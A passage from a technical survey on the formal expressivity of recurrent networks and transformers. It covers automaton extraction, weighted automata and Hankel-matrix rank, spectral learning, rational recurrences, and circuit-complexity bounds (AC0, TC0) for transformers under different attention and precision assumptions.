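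The method works very well on networks that have learned small regular languages. It recovered the correct automaton in under two seconds from each GRU trained on one of the seven Tomita grammars, a standard benchmark whose DFAs have at most five states. Weiss and colleagues also trained GRUs with 50 to 500 hidden units on random ten-state DFAs over three letters. The DFAs extracted within 30 seconds agreed with these networks on about 99.9% of random strings of length 1,000. An older technique by Omlin and Giles, which divides the range of each hidden dimension into equal intervals, had not finished after 1,000 seconds on the same networks, and its partial automata often had more than 60,000 states.

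The language of balanced brackets mixed with letters is not regular, so no DFA can recognise it. L* produced a series of DFAs that were correct up to some nesting depth, and each counterexample raised that depth. It reached depth 8 in 400 seconds, but only depth 2 or 3 when the counterexamples came from random sampling. The non-random search also found an unbalanced string that the GRU accepted, even though the network had classified about 44,600 training strings without error.

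An LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses did worse. It scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, but within seconds the method found that it accepted 25.net, which has no @ sign. The method also failed to extract an accurate DFA. After three minutes L* had proposed one with 134 states and close to chance accuracy, and the next round ran out of time. Weiss and colleagues report that this is typical of networks that have not generalised, and that they often met such networks. L* does not tolerate noise, so it adds states to reproduce the network's stray errors. The final check can also pass a wrong DFA, because the proposed DFA and the coarse automaton can agree with each other while the network differs from both. In one of 54 further runs the method settled on a two-state DFA that matched its network poorly, though in 36 it recovered the training language exactly.

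Membership queries work on any recogniser, and *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) applies the approach to transformers. But Weiss and colleagues' equivalence check tracks how a recurrent network updates its hidden vector at each step, and a transformer has no such update.

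## Weighted automata and rational series as a theory of recurrent networks

A DFA's states are bare labels, whereas a recurrent network's hidden state is a vector of numbers that the network adds and multiplies. Counting states leaves out this arithmetic. A weighted automaton has finitely many states, like a DFA, but attaches numbers to them. Weighted automata describe some recurrent networks exactly, including some whose hidden vectors take infinitely many values. For other networks, one can prove using linear algebra that no weighted automaton gives an exact description.

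### Matrices in place of transitions

A weighted automaton with $r$ states consists of a row vector $\alpha$ with $r$ entries, an $r \times r$ matrix $A_\sigma$ for each symbol $\sigma$, and a column vector $\beta$ with $r$ entries. It maps the string $w = w_1 \dots w_n$ to the number

$$f(w) = \alpha A_{w_1} A_{w_2} \cdots A_{w_n} \beta.$$

A function from strings to numbers is a rational series if some weighted automaton computes it.

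Every DFA can take this form. The vector $\alpha$ has a 1 at the start state, $\beta$ has a 1 at each accepting state, and each row of $A_\sigma$ has a single 1, in the column of the next state. For PARITY, $A_0$ is the identity matrix and $A_1$ swaps the two entries of the vector, so $f(w)$ is 1 if $w$ has an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise.

With other matrices, two states are enough to count the a's in a string of a's and b's:

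$$\alpha = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A_a = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A_b = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \beta = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

On aba, the vector starts at $(1, 0)$, becomes $(1, 1)$ after the first a, is unchanged by the b, and becomes $(1, 2)$ after the last a. Multiplying by $\beta$ picks out the second entry, 2.

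Balle and Mohri, in *Learning Weighted Automata*, describe the same calculation in terms of paths. Entry $(i, j)$ of $A_\sigma$ is the weight of a transition from state $i$ to state $j$ on $\sigma$. A path's weight is the product of its transition weights, its first state's entry in $\alpha$ and its last state's entry in $\beta$, and $f(w)$ is the sum of the weights of all paths that read $w$. In the counting automaton, a path contributes only if it moves from state 1 to state 2, which it can do only on an a. The string aba has two such paths, one for each a, and both have weight 1.

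Evaluating the product from left to right gives the recurrence $h_t = h_{t-1}A_{x_t}$ with $h_0 = \alpha$, which is a recurrent network with a linear update. Entry $i$ of the hidden vector $h_t$ is the total weight of all paths that end in state $i$. *Rational Transductors* (2026) applies this interpretation to the hidden states of deep learning. A "state" here is a coordinate of the hidden vector, not a value that the vector takes, so a two-state automaton can count without limit.

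### The Hankel matrix

The Hankel matrix $H$ of a function $f$ has a row for every string $u$ and a column for every string $v$, and its entry is $f(uv)$, the value on the two strings joined together. It is infinite in both directions. For the function that counts a's, one corner is as follows, with $\varepsilon$ for the empty string:

| | $\varepsilon$ | a | b | aa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
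| a | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| aa | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of linearly independent rows. In this matrix, the row for a string with $m$ a's is $m$ times the row for a, minus $m-1$ times the row for $\varepsilon$. For example, the row for aa is twice $(1,2,1,3)$ minus $(0,1,0,2)$. The rows for $\varepsilon$ and a are not multiples of each other, so the rank is exactly 2.

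The automaton also has two states. The rank of the Hankel matrix equals the smallest number of states of any weighted automaton for $f$, and if the rank is infinite, no weighted automaton computes $f$. Carlyle and Paz (1971) and Fliess (1974) developed this result from Schützenberger's work of 1961. Kiefer's *Notes on Equivalence and Minimization of Weighted Automata* (2020) gives a short proof.

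One direction follows from splitting the product in two. Write $A_u$ for the product of the matrices for $u$. Then

$$f(uv) = (\alpha A_u)(A_v \beta),$$

so $H$ is a matrix with $r$ columns, whose rows are the vectors $\alpha A_u$, times a matrix with $r$ rows. Its rank is therefore at most $r$. Conversely, if $H$ has rank $r$, one can choose $r$ independent rows as a basis and build an automaton whose hidden vector holds the coordinates of the current row in that basis.

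The smallest DFA for a language has one state for each distinct row of the language's Hankel matrix, while a weighted automaton needs only one for each linearly independent row. The Hankel matrix of the counting function has infinitely many distinct rows but only two linearly independent ones.

### Recovering an automaton from its values

Spectral learning turns this proof into an algorithm:

1. Choose a finite set of prefixes and a finite set of suffixes, both containing the empty string. Estimate the block $H$ with entries $f(uv)$ and, for each symbol $\sigma$, the block $H_\sigma$ with entries $f(u\sigma v)$.
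2. Factor $H$ as $PS$, where $P$ has $r$ columns, $S$ has $r$ rows, and $r$ is the rank of $H$.
3. Solve $P A_\sigma S = H_\sigma$ for each matrix $A_\sigma$.
4. Solve $\alpha S = $ the row of $H$ for the empty prefix, and $P\beta = $ the column of $H$ for the empty suffix.

Step 3 works because $f(u\sigma v) = (\alpha A_u) A_\sigma (A_v \beta)$. For the counting function, $\varepsilon$ and a are enough as both prefixes and suffixes. The simplest factorisation takes $P$ to be the identity and $S$ to be $H$ itself, which gives

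$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H_a = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_a = H_a H^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

with $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $A_b$ as before. On aba the hidden vector is now $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,2)$, and the output is again 2. The new $A_a$ differs from the original, but Kiefer shows that any two smallest automata for the same function differ only by a change of basis.

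Balle and Mohri show that for a function of rank $r$, prefixes and suffixes shorter than $r$ symbols suffice. With real data the entries are estimates, such as the frequencies of strings in a sample, and even small errors usually give the block full rank. The algorithm then uses a singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces ordered by size. To get an automaton with $n$ states, it keeps only the $n$ largest pieces.

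Finding the smallest DFA that fits a sample is NP-hard, whereas spectral learning only has to solve linear equations. The comparison is not entirely fair, because spectral learning cannot work from an arbitrary sample. It needs good numerical estimates of $f$ for every string in its blocks, and yes-or-no labels are often a poor substitute.

### From numbers to languages

A weighted automaton that outputs only 0 and 1 recognises a regular language. If its Hankel matrix has rank $r$, a row's entries in $r$ suitable columns determine the whole row. Each of those entries is 0 or 1, so the matrix has at most $2^r$ distinct rows, and a DFA with at most $2^r$ states recognises the language.

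Applying a test to the output allows much more. Changing $A_b$ in the counting automaton to

$$A_b = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

makes it compute the number of a's minus the number of b's, written $\#a - \#b$. Accepting whenever the output is non-zero gives the language of strings with unequal numbers of a's and b's. This language is not regular. If it were, the strings with equal numbers would also form a regular language, and so would those among them in which all the a's come first. But that language is $a^nb^n$.

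Accepting when the output is positive gives MAJORITY, with a in the role of 1. A threshold can also test for equality. Sums, differences and products of rational series are rational, so $\tfrac12 - (\#a - \#b)^2$ is a rational series, and it is positive exactly when a word has as many a's as b's. *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures* (Merrill, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) uses a variant that is negative whenever an a follows a b. The variant's Hankel matrix has rank 7, so seven states and a threshold are enough for $a^nb^n$.

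Such results are informative only if the test is simple. A weighted automaton with two states can compute the value of a binary number by doubling the old value at each symbol and adding the new bit, so reading 101 gives the values 1, 2 and 5 in turn. In base 3, with the digits 1 and 2 standing for the two symbols, every string gets its own number, so an unrestricted test on that number could recognise any language. The same problem makes attention's exponential state complexity uninformative.

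### Gates that depend only on the input

Peng, Schwartz and colleagues (2018), in *Rational Recurrences*, asked which recurrent networks are weighted automata in disguise. They call a network's recurrence rational if a weighted automaton computes each entry of its hidden vector. Their main example is a simplified gated network in which each entry $c$ follows the rule

$$c_t = \varphi(x_t)\, c_{t-1} + \mu(x_t).$$

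The forget gate $\varphi$ and the input $\mu$ depend on the current symbol but not on the previous hidden vector. The automaton for this entry has two states and the matrices

$$A_x = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \mu(x) \\ 0 & \varphi(x) \end{pmatrix},$$

since multiplying $(1, c)$ by $A_x$ gives $(1, \mu(x) + \varphi(x)c)$. The automaton that counts a's is the case where $\varphi$ is always 1 and $\mu$ is 1 on a and 0 on b. Setting $\varphi$ to 2 and $\mu$ to the input bit gives the binary value, although a gate between 0 and 1 cannot do this.

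Several published designs have this form, including the simple recurrent unit (SRU), which omits the dependence on the previous hidden vector to speed up computation. Merrill's survey also notes that restricting the update in this way can reduce computation. The quasi-recurrent network (QRNN) is similar, but its gates depend on the last $K$ symbols, so its automaton must store the previous $K-1$. Peng and colleagues estimate that this takes about $2|\Sigma|^{K-1}$ states for each entry, or 20,000 for a vocabulary of 10,000 words and a window of two. They regard this result as more conceptual than practical.

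Peng and colleagues also used the correspondence to design networks. A two-state automaton of this kind can reach its final state after one input symbol, so it detects patterns of single words. A three-state automaton detects pairs of words, possibly with a gap between them. Peng and colleagues combined the two in a four-state automaton and tested the resulting network on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. With two layers and 10 million parameters, the network had a perplexity, a measure of prediction error, of 66.3, compared with 69.2 for the two-state design and 69.5 for the three-state one. An LSTM with 24 million parameters scored 71.4 in earlier work, although Peng and colleagues acknowledge that careful tuning makes LSTMs much better than that. These results suggest that using gates that ignored the hidden vector did not greatly hinder the modelling of English.

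### Second-order networks

A simple recurrent network computes $Wh + Ux$ before applying tanh, so the symbol adds a vector to the result but has no influence on how $W$ acts on $h$. In a weighted automaton, the symbol chooses the matrix. The recurrent network that matches this is the *second-order* network, whose update multiplies entries of the hidden vector by entries of the input:

$$h_t[j] = \sum_{i}\sum_{\sigma} T[i, \sigma, j]\; h_{t-1}[i]\; x_t[\sigma].$$

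Here $T$ is a three-dimensional array of weights. If $x_t$ is one-hot, with a 1 for the current symbol $\sigma$ and 0 elsewhere, it selects one slice of $T$, the matrix $A_\sigma$. Rabusseau, Li and Precup (2018) proved in *Connecting Weighted Automata and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning* that on one-hot inputs, second-order networks with no non-linearity compute exactly the functions that weighted automata compute, with the number of hidden units equal to the number of states.

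The products $h[i]\,x[\sigma]$ serve the same function as the pair neurons in the construction of a DFA from all-or-none neurons, so a linear second-order network can compute PARITY with two units.

The equivalence makes these networks unusually easy to analyse. Checking whether an arbitrary recurrent network matches a given automaton is impossible in general. But Kiefer shows that two weighted automata with $r_1$ and $r_2$ states compute the same function if they agree on all strings of length at most $r_1 + r_2 - 1$, and that an algorithm can check this in polynomial time. The same therefore holds for linear second-order networks with rational weights. (It holds for the numbers they output. Whether two automata recognise the same language once a threshold is applied is undecidable.)

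Spectral learning also works for linear second-order networks, and Rabusseau and colleagues extended it to inputs that are arbitrary vectors instead of symbols. This is possible because the network's output is linear in each input vector separately, so its values on sequences of one-hot vectors determine its values on all other sequences. They describe their algorithm as the first for these networks that provably converges to the right function. They tested it only in simulations on toy problems, where further training by gradient descent could improve the learned network considerably.

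### Why the LSTM falls outside

Peng and colleagues conjectured that simple recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs are not rational, because their updates pass the previous hidden vector through a non-linear function. In 2020, Merrill and several co-authors, including Weiss and two of the authors of *Rational Recurrences*, examined the question for saturated networks, whose gates take only their extreme values. They classified architectures both by state complexity and by whether the recurrence is rational:

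| Bits to store a state at length $n$ | Rational | Not rational |
|---|---|---|
| constant | simple recurrent network, GRU, convolutional network | none |
| $O(\log n)$ | QRNN | LSTM, one layer of attention |
| $O(n)$ | unrestricted weighted automaton | recurrent network with a stack |

The conjecture fails for the saturated simple network and GRU. Both are finite-state, and any function that a finite-state machine computes is a rational series, because a weighted automaton can compute it using the DFA's matrices, with the output for each state in $\beta$. For the same reason, one cell of the table has no entries.

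For the LSTM the conjecture is correct. The proof uses a function that subtracts b's from a's but stops at zero. On a string of $i$ a's followed by $j$ b's its value is $\max(i-j, 0)$, which gives this block of the Hankel matrix:

| | $\varepsilon$ | b | bb | bbb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| aa | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| aaa | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In each row after the first, the last non-zero entry is one column further right than in the row above. The rows are linearly independent, so the rank grows without limit as the block grows. Therefore no weighted automaton computes any function with these values.

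An LSTM can keep a single counter from falling below zero. Its input gate depends on the previous hidden vector, so the gate can close when the symbol is b and the counter is at zero. Merrill and colleagues call this counter awareness. A QRNN's gates depend only on recent symbols, so its counter continues below zero.

The difference affects which languages the networks can recognise, though a stronger final classifier makes up for some of it. An LSTM with a linear threshold recognises $a^nb^n$, but a QRNN with the same kind of threshold does not. After enough b's, each further b changes the weighted sum of the QRNN's counters by a constant amount, so the sum cannot go from negative to positive and back to negative, as it would have to for the network to accept only the correct number of b's. The QRNN can recognise the language if its classifier has one more layer.

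No classifier helps a one-layer QRNN with the strings that *begin* with $a^nb^n$ for some $n \ge 1$ and continue in any way. Take a window of two symbols and the strings

aaabbbaaabbbaaabbb and aaabbaaabbbbaaabbb.

The first belongs to the language and the second does not, but both contain the same pairs of neighbouring symbols the same number of times. The QRNN therefore makes the same additions to its counters, in a different order. Resets could make the order matter, but both strings end in bbbaaabbb, which contains every possible pair. Any counter that resets does so for the last time within this shared ending, so each counter finishes with the same value on both strings. An LSTM avoids this by recording that the counts have matched at the moment they do.

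Merrill and colleagues trained networks on strings of length 64 and tested them on strings of up to 2,048. Their original runs mistakenly used a weaker version of the QRNN, and an erratum reports new runs. On the language of strings in which $\#a$ and $\#b$ differ by less than 5, all the networks scored 100% at the training length. On longer strings, the one-layer QRNN with a linear threshold lost accuracy sooner than the LSTM, the two-layer QRNN and the QRNN with a stronger classifier. On the language of strings that begin with $a^nb^n$, with either classifier, the one-layer QRNN did worse than the LSTM and the two-layer QRNN. Both results agree with the theory for saturated networks.

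LSTMs and weighted automata can each compute functions that the other cannot. For example, a weighted automaton can compute the binary value of a string, which can double with every symbol, but an LSTM cannot, because its counter grows by at most 1 per symbol.

### Non-linear updates and rounding

Recurrent networks can go beyond rational series without the LSTM's gates. A single ReLU unit that adds 1 on a, subtracts 1 on b and replaces negative results with 0 also computes $\max(i-j, 0)$ on these strings. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (2017) studies ReLU networks as functions from strings to numbers, like rational series, but the Hankel theorem does not apply to them in general. Their values need not come from a product of matrices that can be split in two, so the rank need not be finite. The same is true of networks that apply tanh to a sum that includes the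 previous hidden vector, unless saturation or rounding leaves only finitely many values.

Rounding is a problem for the linear networks as well, since the theory assumes exact numbers. If the automaton that counts a's stores its count as an 8-bit unsigned integer that wraps round from 255 to 0, it computes the number of a's modulo 256. In 16-bit floating point, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, so the count stops there. The same matrices thus give two different finite-state machines, neither of which is the counter the theory describes.

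Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026), in *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models*, argue that the arithmetic is part of the network under analysis. They report a similar reversal for linear recurrent layers whose matrices are diagonal with no negative entries. In floating point, such layers cannot count modulo any even number, so they cannot recognise PARITY, but with unsigned integers they can count modulo every even number. In *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026) connect today's linear recurrent layers with weighted automata. They avoid the problem by assuming a number system in which addition and multiplication are associative and multiplication distributes over addition. Floating-point arithmetic satisfies these laws only approximately.

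### Why softmax attention does not fit

Attention fails to fit the matrix form for a reason of its own, which is that it divides by a total over all positions. With equal scores at every position, attention can return the fraction of a's in a string, as it does for MAJORITY. For $i$ a's followed by $j$ b's, that fraction is $i/(i+j)$. With $i$ and $j$ running from 1 to 3, the Hankel block is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & 1/3 & 1/4 \\ 2/3 & 1/2 & 2/5 \\ 3/4 & 3/5 & 1/2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

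Dividing row $i$ by $i$ leaves a Cauchy matrix with entries $1/(i+j)$, which has full rank at every size. The fraction of a's is therefore not a rational series, even though the number of a's and the length of the string both are.

Despite the division, one softmax attention layer without position encodings, followed directly by a linear threshold, recognises only languages that a weighted automaton with a threshold can recognise. A symbol's score depends only on the symbol and the query, so the numerator $N$ and the denominator $D$ of the attention are running sums, and a two-state gated automaton with $\varphi = 1$ can compute each. The query depends on the last symbol, so we need a pair of sums for each possible last symbol. Since $D$ is positive, $N/D$ exceeds a threshold $c$ exactly when $N - cD$ exceeds zero, and $N - cD$ is a rational series.

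This no longer works once a non-linear function or another layer processes the quotient. Merrill and colleagues proved that saturated attention is not rational by adding a small feed-forward network that outputs 0 if $\#a = \#b$ and 1 otherwise. The Hankel block for a's followed by b's then has 0s on the diagonal and 1s everywhere else, so its rank is infinite. They also found that such a layer needs only $O(\log n)$ bits, rather than the $O(n)$ needed for the vectors at all positions, because without position encodings the order of the vectors is irrelevant and a count of each symbol is enough. In a second layer, the vector at each position is itself a quotient that depends on everything before it, so there is no longer a finite alphabet of inputs with one matrix for each. A transformer can still simulate a weighted automaton on strings of bounded length.

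Trained transformers may nevertheless come close to a low-rank description on ordinary text. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) built a relative of the Hankel matrix from the outputs of language models. Its rows are opening passages, its columns are possible continuations, and its entries are essentially the logarithms of the model's next-token probabilities. A low-rank matrix approximated it well for a wide range of models. This structure was absent at the start of training but emerged early on. However, the singular values of the matrix for the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo shrink gradually, following a power law, without dropping to zero. The finding concerns average accuracy on sampled text and does not limit the languages that a transformer can recognise.

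## Why a transformer is analysed as a circuit

An automaton applies one transition function once per symbol, and so does a recurrent network. A transformer has no such function, so theorists instead count how many operations must run in sequence to produce the answer. This number, the depth, is the same however long the string is. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, give this fixed-depth, parallel computation as the main reason why circuit classes suit transformers better than the Chomsky hierarchy does. They consider the hierarchy a better match for networks with explicit state transitions, such as recurrent ones.

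The argument for an upper bound on transformers has three premises:

1. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, $L$, however long the input.
2. Within a layer, the vector at each position depends only on vectors from the layer below, so no position has to wait for another.
3. Each operation in a layer (scores, normalisation, weighted sum, feed-forward network) has a circuit of constant depth and polynomial size.

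If each of the $L$ layers has a circuit of depth at most $D$, stacking them gives a circuit of depth at most $LD$, plus a constant for the embedding and the final decision. For an input of length $n$, a layer has $n$ positions and $n^2$ scores per head, so the size stays polynomial in $n$. The transformer is therefore a circuit family of constant depth and polynomial size.

The first premise is part of the definition of the architecture. The second holds even under future masking. Position 5 then attends to positions 1 to 5, but it uses their vectors from the layer below, which are all ready at the same moment. A recurrent network breaks this premise, because $h_t$ needs $h_{t-1}$. Written out as a circuit, the PARITY network is a chain of about $n$ exclusive ors with a depth of about $3n$. (PARITY also has much shallower circuits, so breaking the premise does not by itself make recurrent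 networks more powerful. It only means that this argument puts no limit on them.)

The third premise needs proof, and the proof depends on the type of attention and the precision of the numbers. *Average Attention Transformers and Arithmetic Circuits* (Ehrmuth and Strieker, 2026) identifies the difficult part as pooling, the step in which attention combines the values at $n$ positions into one. Pooling is the only operation in a layer whose number of inputs grows with $n$. If pooling and the other operations all have constant-depth circuits with the same kinds of gates, then so does the whole transformer. Position encodings add nothing to the depth, because the circuit for length $n$ can contain them as constants.

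### Small values and lookup tables

The other operations are easy when their inputs are short. Any function of $m$ bits has a depth-3 circuit, built like the large PARITY circuit earlier, with a layer of NOT gates, then one AND gate for each input on which the function is 1, then an OR gate. This circuit is a lookup table with up to $2^m$ rows. That is far too many when $m = n$, but when $m = c\log_2 n$ the table has at most $2^{c \log_2 n} = n^c$ rows, which is polynomial in $n$.

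At $n = 1{,}024$, for example, a score that depends on two ten-bit values needs a table of about a million rows. The number of rows depends only on the number of input bits, so exponentials, divisions and entire feed-forward networks all fit into such tables, provided that each works on a fixed number of values with $O(\log n)$ bits apiece. For each kind of attention, it remains to determine whether the values stay that short from layer to layer and which gates are needed to combine $n$ of them.

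### Unique hard attention: AC0

Hao, Angluin and Frank (2022), in *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers*, proved that transformers with unique hard attention recognise only languages in AC0. Their model allows any values inside the network, including real numbers with infinitely many digits, and any functions to compute them. In the first half of the proof, they show that this freedom does not let the model recognise any more languages.

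Unique hard attention returns an exact copy of one earlier value, so one can replace every value with a record of where it came from. Before the first layer, the record at position $i$ is the triple (symbol, $i$, $n$). In each layer, a position's new record consists of its old record and the $H$ records copied by the heads, one per head. After $k$ layers a record contains $(H+1)^k$ triples, each taking about $2\log_2 n$ bits plus a constant. Since $H$ and $k$ are fixed, the record has $O(\log n)$ bits. The original value is a function of the record, so the replacement loses no information.

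Attention scores may be arbitrary real numbers, but unique hard attention uses only their order. Hao and colleagues therefore replace each score with its rank among all scores that can occur on inputs of length $n$, an integer with $O(\log n)$ bits.

The second half of the proof builds the attention step from AND, OR and NOT gates. For one head at one position, take the scores 2, 0, 2 and 1 again:

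1. For each position, a lookup table computes the score (depth 3).
2. For each pair of positions, another table tests whether the first score is at least as high as the second (depth 3).
3. For each position, an AND gate over its comparisons tests whether its score is the maximum. The results are 1, 0, 1, 0 (depth 1).
4. For each position, an AND gate tests that it has the maximum and that no earlier position does. The results are 1, 0, 0, 0 (depth 2, with the NOT gates).
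5. AND gates multiply each position's record by its result from step 4, and OR gates merge the products. The output is the record at position 1 (depth 2).

These steps add 11 to the depth for each layer, whatever the input length. The new record is the old one with the copies attached, so forming it takes no gates. After the last layer, a lookup table makes the decision. A transformer with $L$ layers thus becomes a circuit of depth $11L + 3$.

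Strobl and colleagues report that Hahn had already shown in 2020 that such transformers cannot recognise PARITY or Dyck-1, by adapting the technique Furst, Saxe and Sipser used to show that PARITY is not in AC0. The circuit construction makes that adaptation unnecessary because it rules out every language known to lie outside AC0.

AC0 still contains languages that some other devices cannot recognise. No fixed number of counters is enough to recognise palindromes, but Hao and colleagues construct a transformer that does so with two layers and one head. In the first layer, each position attends to its mirror image and records whether the two symbols differ. In the second, the final position, which holds an end marker, attends to the leftmost mismatch if there is one. Given abcca, the transformer finds that the b at position 2 doesn't match the c at position 4, and rejects the string.

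The polynomial in this proof can be enormous. With two heads and four layers, a record contains 81 triples. For bit strings of length 1,000, each triple takes 22 bits, so the record has 1,782 bits and the table for the final decision has up to $2^{1782}$ rows. There are only $2^{1000}$ bit strings of that length, so a list of the accepted ones would be shorter. A more careful construction would shrink the table, but this kind of proof bounds growth and may give no useful bound at lengths that occur in practice.

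### Average hard attention: TC0

The records stop working when attention averages over positions. Hao and colleagues point out that an average can involve any subset of the positions, so the number of possible values grows exponentially with $n$, and $O(\log n)$ bits cannot distinguish them all.

Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith (2021), in *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits*, show how much can go wrong. Let the value at position $i$ be $1/p_i$ if the symbol is 1, where $p_i$ is the $i$-th prime number, and 0 otherwise. One head that attends equally to all positions returns the average of these values, and multiplying by $n$ gives their sum. For 1011 the sum is

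$$\frac12 + \frac15 + \frac17 = \frac{59}{70}, \qquad 70 = 2 \cdot 5 \cdot 7.$$

The prime factors of the denominator show that positions 1, 3 and 4 hold a 1. The fraction therefore encodes the whole string, and if the feed-forward network may be any function of that fraction, one layer can recognise any language, including undecidable ones.

Merrill and colleagues prevent this by requiring every denominator to be a power of 2, as in floating-point numbers. The common denominator of $1/2$, $1/4$ and $1/8$ is then the largest of the three, 8, whereas $1/2$, $1/5$ and $1/7$ need the product of their denominators, 70. The sum of $n$ such numbers with $O(\log n)$ bits each therefore also has $O(\log n)$ bits. By induction over the layers, so does every value in the network, and lookup tables can again compute every function applied to a single value.

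In the attention step, the circuit finds the maximum score as before, sets the values at all other positions to 0, adds up the remaining values, counts the tied positions, and divides the sum by the count. It can use another lookup table for the division because both numbers are short. The only new kind of operation is summing over $n$ positions, which the circuit does once for the values and once for the count.

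### Why adding n numbers takes majority gates

Adding *two* numbers needs no majority gates. The only difficulty is the carry, which seems to travel through the digits one at a time. A constant-depth circuit can compute all the carries at once. Number the digits from the right. There is a carry into digit $i$ exactly when some lower digit $j$ generates one and every digit in between passes it on:

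$$c_i = \bigvee_{j<i}\Big(x_j \wedge y_j \wedge \bigwedge_{j<k<i}(x_k \vee y_k)\Big).$$

Each carry is an OR of ANDs of ORs, so its depth is 3 regardless of the number of digits.

Adding $n$ numbers is harder than adding two, even when each is a single bit. The last binary digit of the sum of $n$ bits is 1 exactly when the number of 1s is odd. Any circuit that adds $n$ bits therefore also computes PARITY, which no AC0 circuit can do. Comparing the sum with $n/2$ also decides MAJORITY.

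Majority gates make the sum easy to compute. As before, padding with constants turns a majority gate into a test for "at least $k$ ones". The sum equals $k$ when the test for $k$ succeeds and the test for $k+1$ fails, and each binary digit of the sum is an OR over the values of $k$ that have a 1 in that place. For longer numbers, a bit worth $2^b$ is connected to each test by $2^b$ wires. To add 3, 1 and 2, the bits in the units place switch on two wires and the bits in the twos place switch on four. The tests up to "at least 6" succeed and "at least 7" fails, so the sum is 6. A number with $c\log_2 n$ bits is less than $n^c$, so the number of wires stays polynomial.

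Average hard attention over such floating-point numbers is therefore in TC0. It is not in AC0, because one head with equal weights recognises MAJORITY, which AC0 circuits cannot compute. Moving from unique to average hard attention corresponds to adding majority gates to the circuit.

### Softmax attention

The exponentials in softmax are generally irrational, so no finite number of bits can represent them exactly. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) avoids this problem by assuming log precision. It also requires each function inside the network to be computable with $O(\log n)$ bits of memory. The circuit can then use another lookup table to compute the exponential of a score.

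The sums need more care than before because the terms are floating-point numbers $m \cdot 2^e$, whose exponents may be very different. Merrill and Sabharwal multiply all terms by one large power of 2 to make them integers, add the integers exactly, and cut the result back to $O(\log n)$ bits. An exponent with $O(\log n)$ bits can be as large as a power of $n$, so the integers may have polynomially many bits. Repeating wires no longer works, since a bit with place value $2^{1000}$ would need $2^{1000}$ wires, but by a classical theorem, other constant-depth circuits with majority gates can add these integers.

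If $d_\oplus$ is the depth of the circuit for adding $n$ numbers, the depth of the whole is

$$3 + (9 + 2d_\oplus)L.$$

The first 3 is for the embedding. Each layer has three lookup tables of depth 3, for the scores, the weighted values and the feed-forward network. It also has two sums, for the normalising total and the weighted average. The proof does not depend on the formula for softmax, so it covers any attention function that meets the precision assumption.

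The TC0 limit does not appear to come from rounding. *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) proves the same limit without any rounding for transformers with average hard attention, rational weights and no layer normalisation. An exact average of $n$ fractions may need a denominator with as many bits as all the original denominators combined, so each layer can multiply the number of bits by $n$. After $L$ layers, numbers can have $O(pn^L)$ bits, where $p$ is the number of bits in a position encoding. This length is still polynomial, and constant-depth majority circuits can add, multiply and divide numbers of that length, so these transformers remain in TC0.

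This does not contradict the construction with prime numbers. Chiang's transformers have ordinary feed-forward networks with fixed weights. The construction instead gets its unlimited power from a feed-forward step that can factor a denominator of any size and look up an arbitrary answer, not from exact fractions alone.

For softmax, Chiang allows polynomially many bits instead of $O(\log n)$ and computes the exponentials from the first terms of their Taylor series. Another theorem covers softmax transformers with exact real arithmetic, provided that the output is always at least $2^{-n^c}$ from the decision boundary for some constant $c$. Chiang concedes that such precision is far beyond anything practical, but the results show that these transformers stay in TC0 even at that precision.

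### Fixed precision and the order of rounding

The proofs for softmax assume that all $n$ terms are added exactly and the sum is rounded once at the end, but actual hardware has a fixed number of bits and rounds after every addition. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) analyses this more realistic procedure using an automaton. Fixed precision allows only finitely many numbers, so a running total that is rounded at each step is a finite automaton whose states are those numbers and whose input symbols are the terms.

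Every transition of this automaton preserves the order of the states, because if $x \ge x'$, then $x + y$ rounded is at least $x' + y$ rounded. If a sequence of terms raises the total from $x$ to a larger number, repeating the sequence can never bring it back down to $x$. The total rises until it reaches a value where it stays. An automaton for PARITY cannot behave like this, because each 1 swaps its two states, so repeated 1s make it cycle between them. McNaughton and Papert showed in 1971 that automata without such cycles have AC0 circuits. Fixed-precision transformers therefore recognise only languages in AC0, even with softmax and even if the vectors grow polynomially with $n$.

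The property depends on how the arithmetic handles overflow. Li and colleagues replace a sum that is too large with the largest available number. If 8-bit unsigned integers wrap round instead, 255 + 1 is 0, which is less than 254 + 1, so addition no longer preserves order and a running total can cycle. Overflow handling also determined which languages a linear recurrent layer could recognise.

For log precision with rounding after each addition, Li and colleagues prove the TC0 bound for fixed-point numbers, which have no exponent, but leave the question open for floating-point numbers. At log precision the number of states grows with $n$, so the depth of a circuit built in the same way would grow too. The TC0 bound for log-precision softmax therefore depends on an assumption about summation that real hardware does not satisfy.

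### Uniformity

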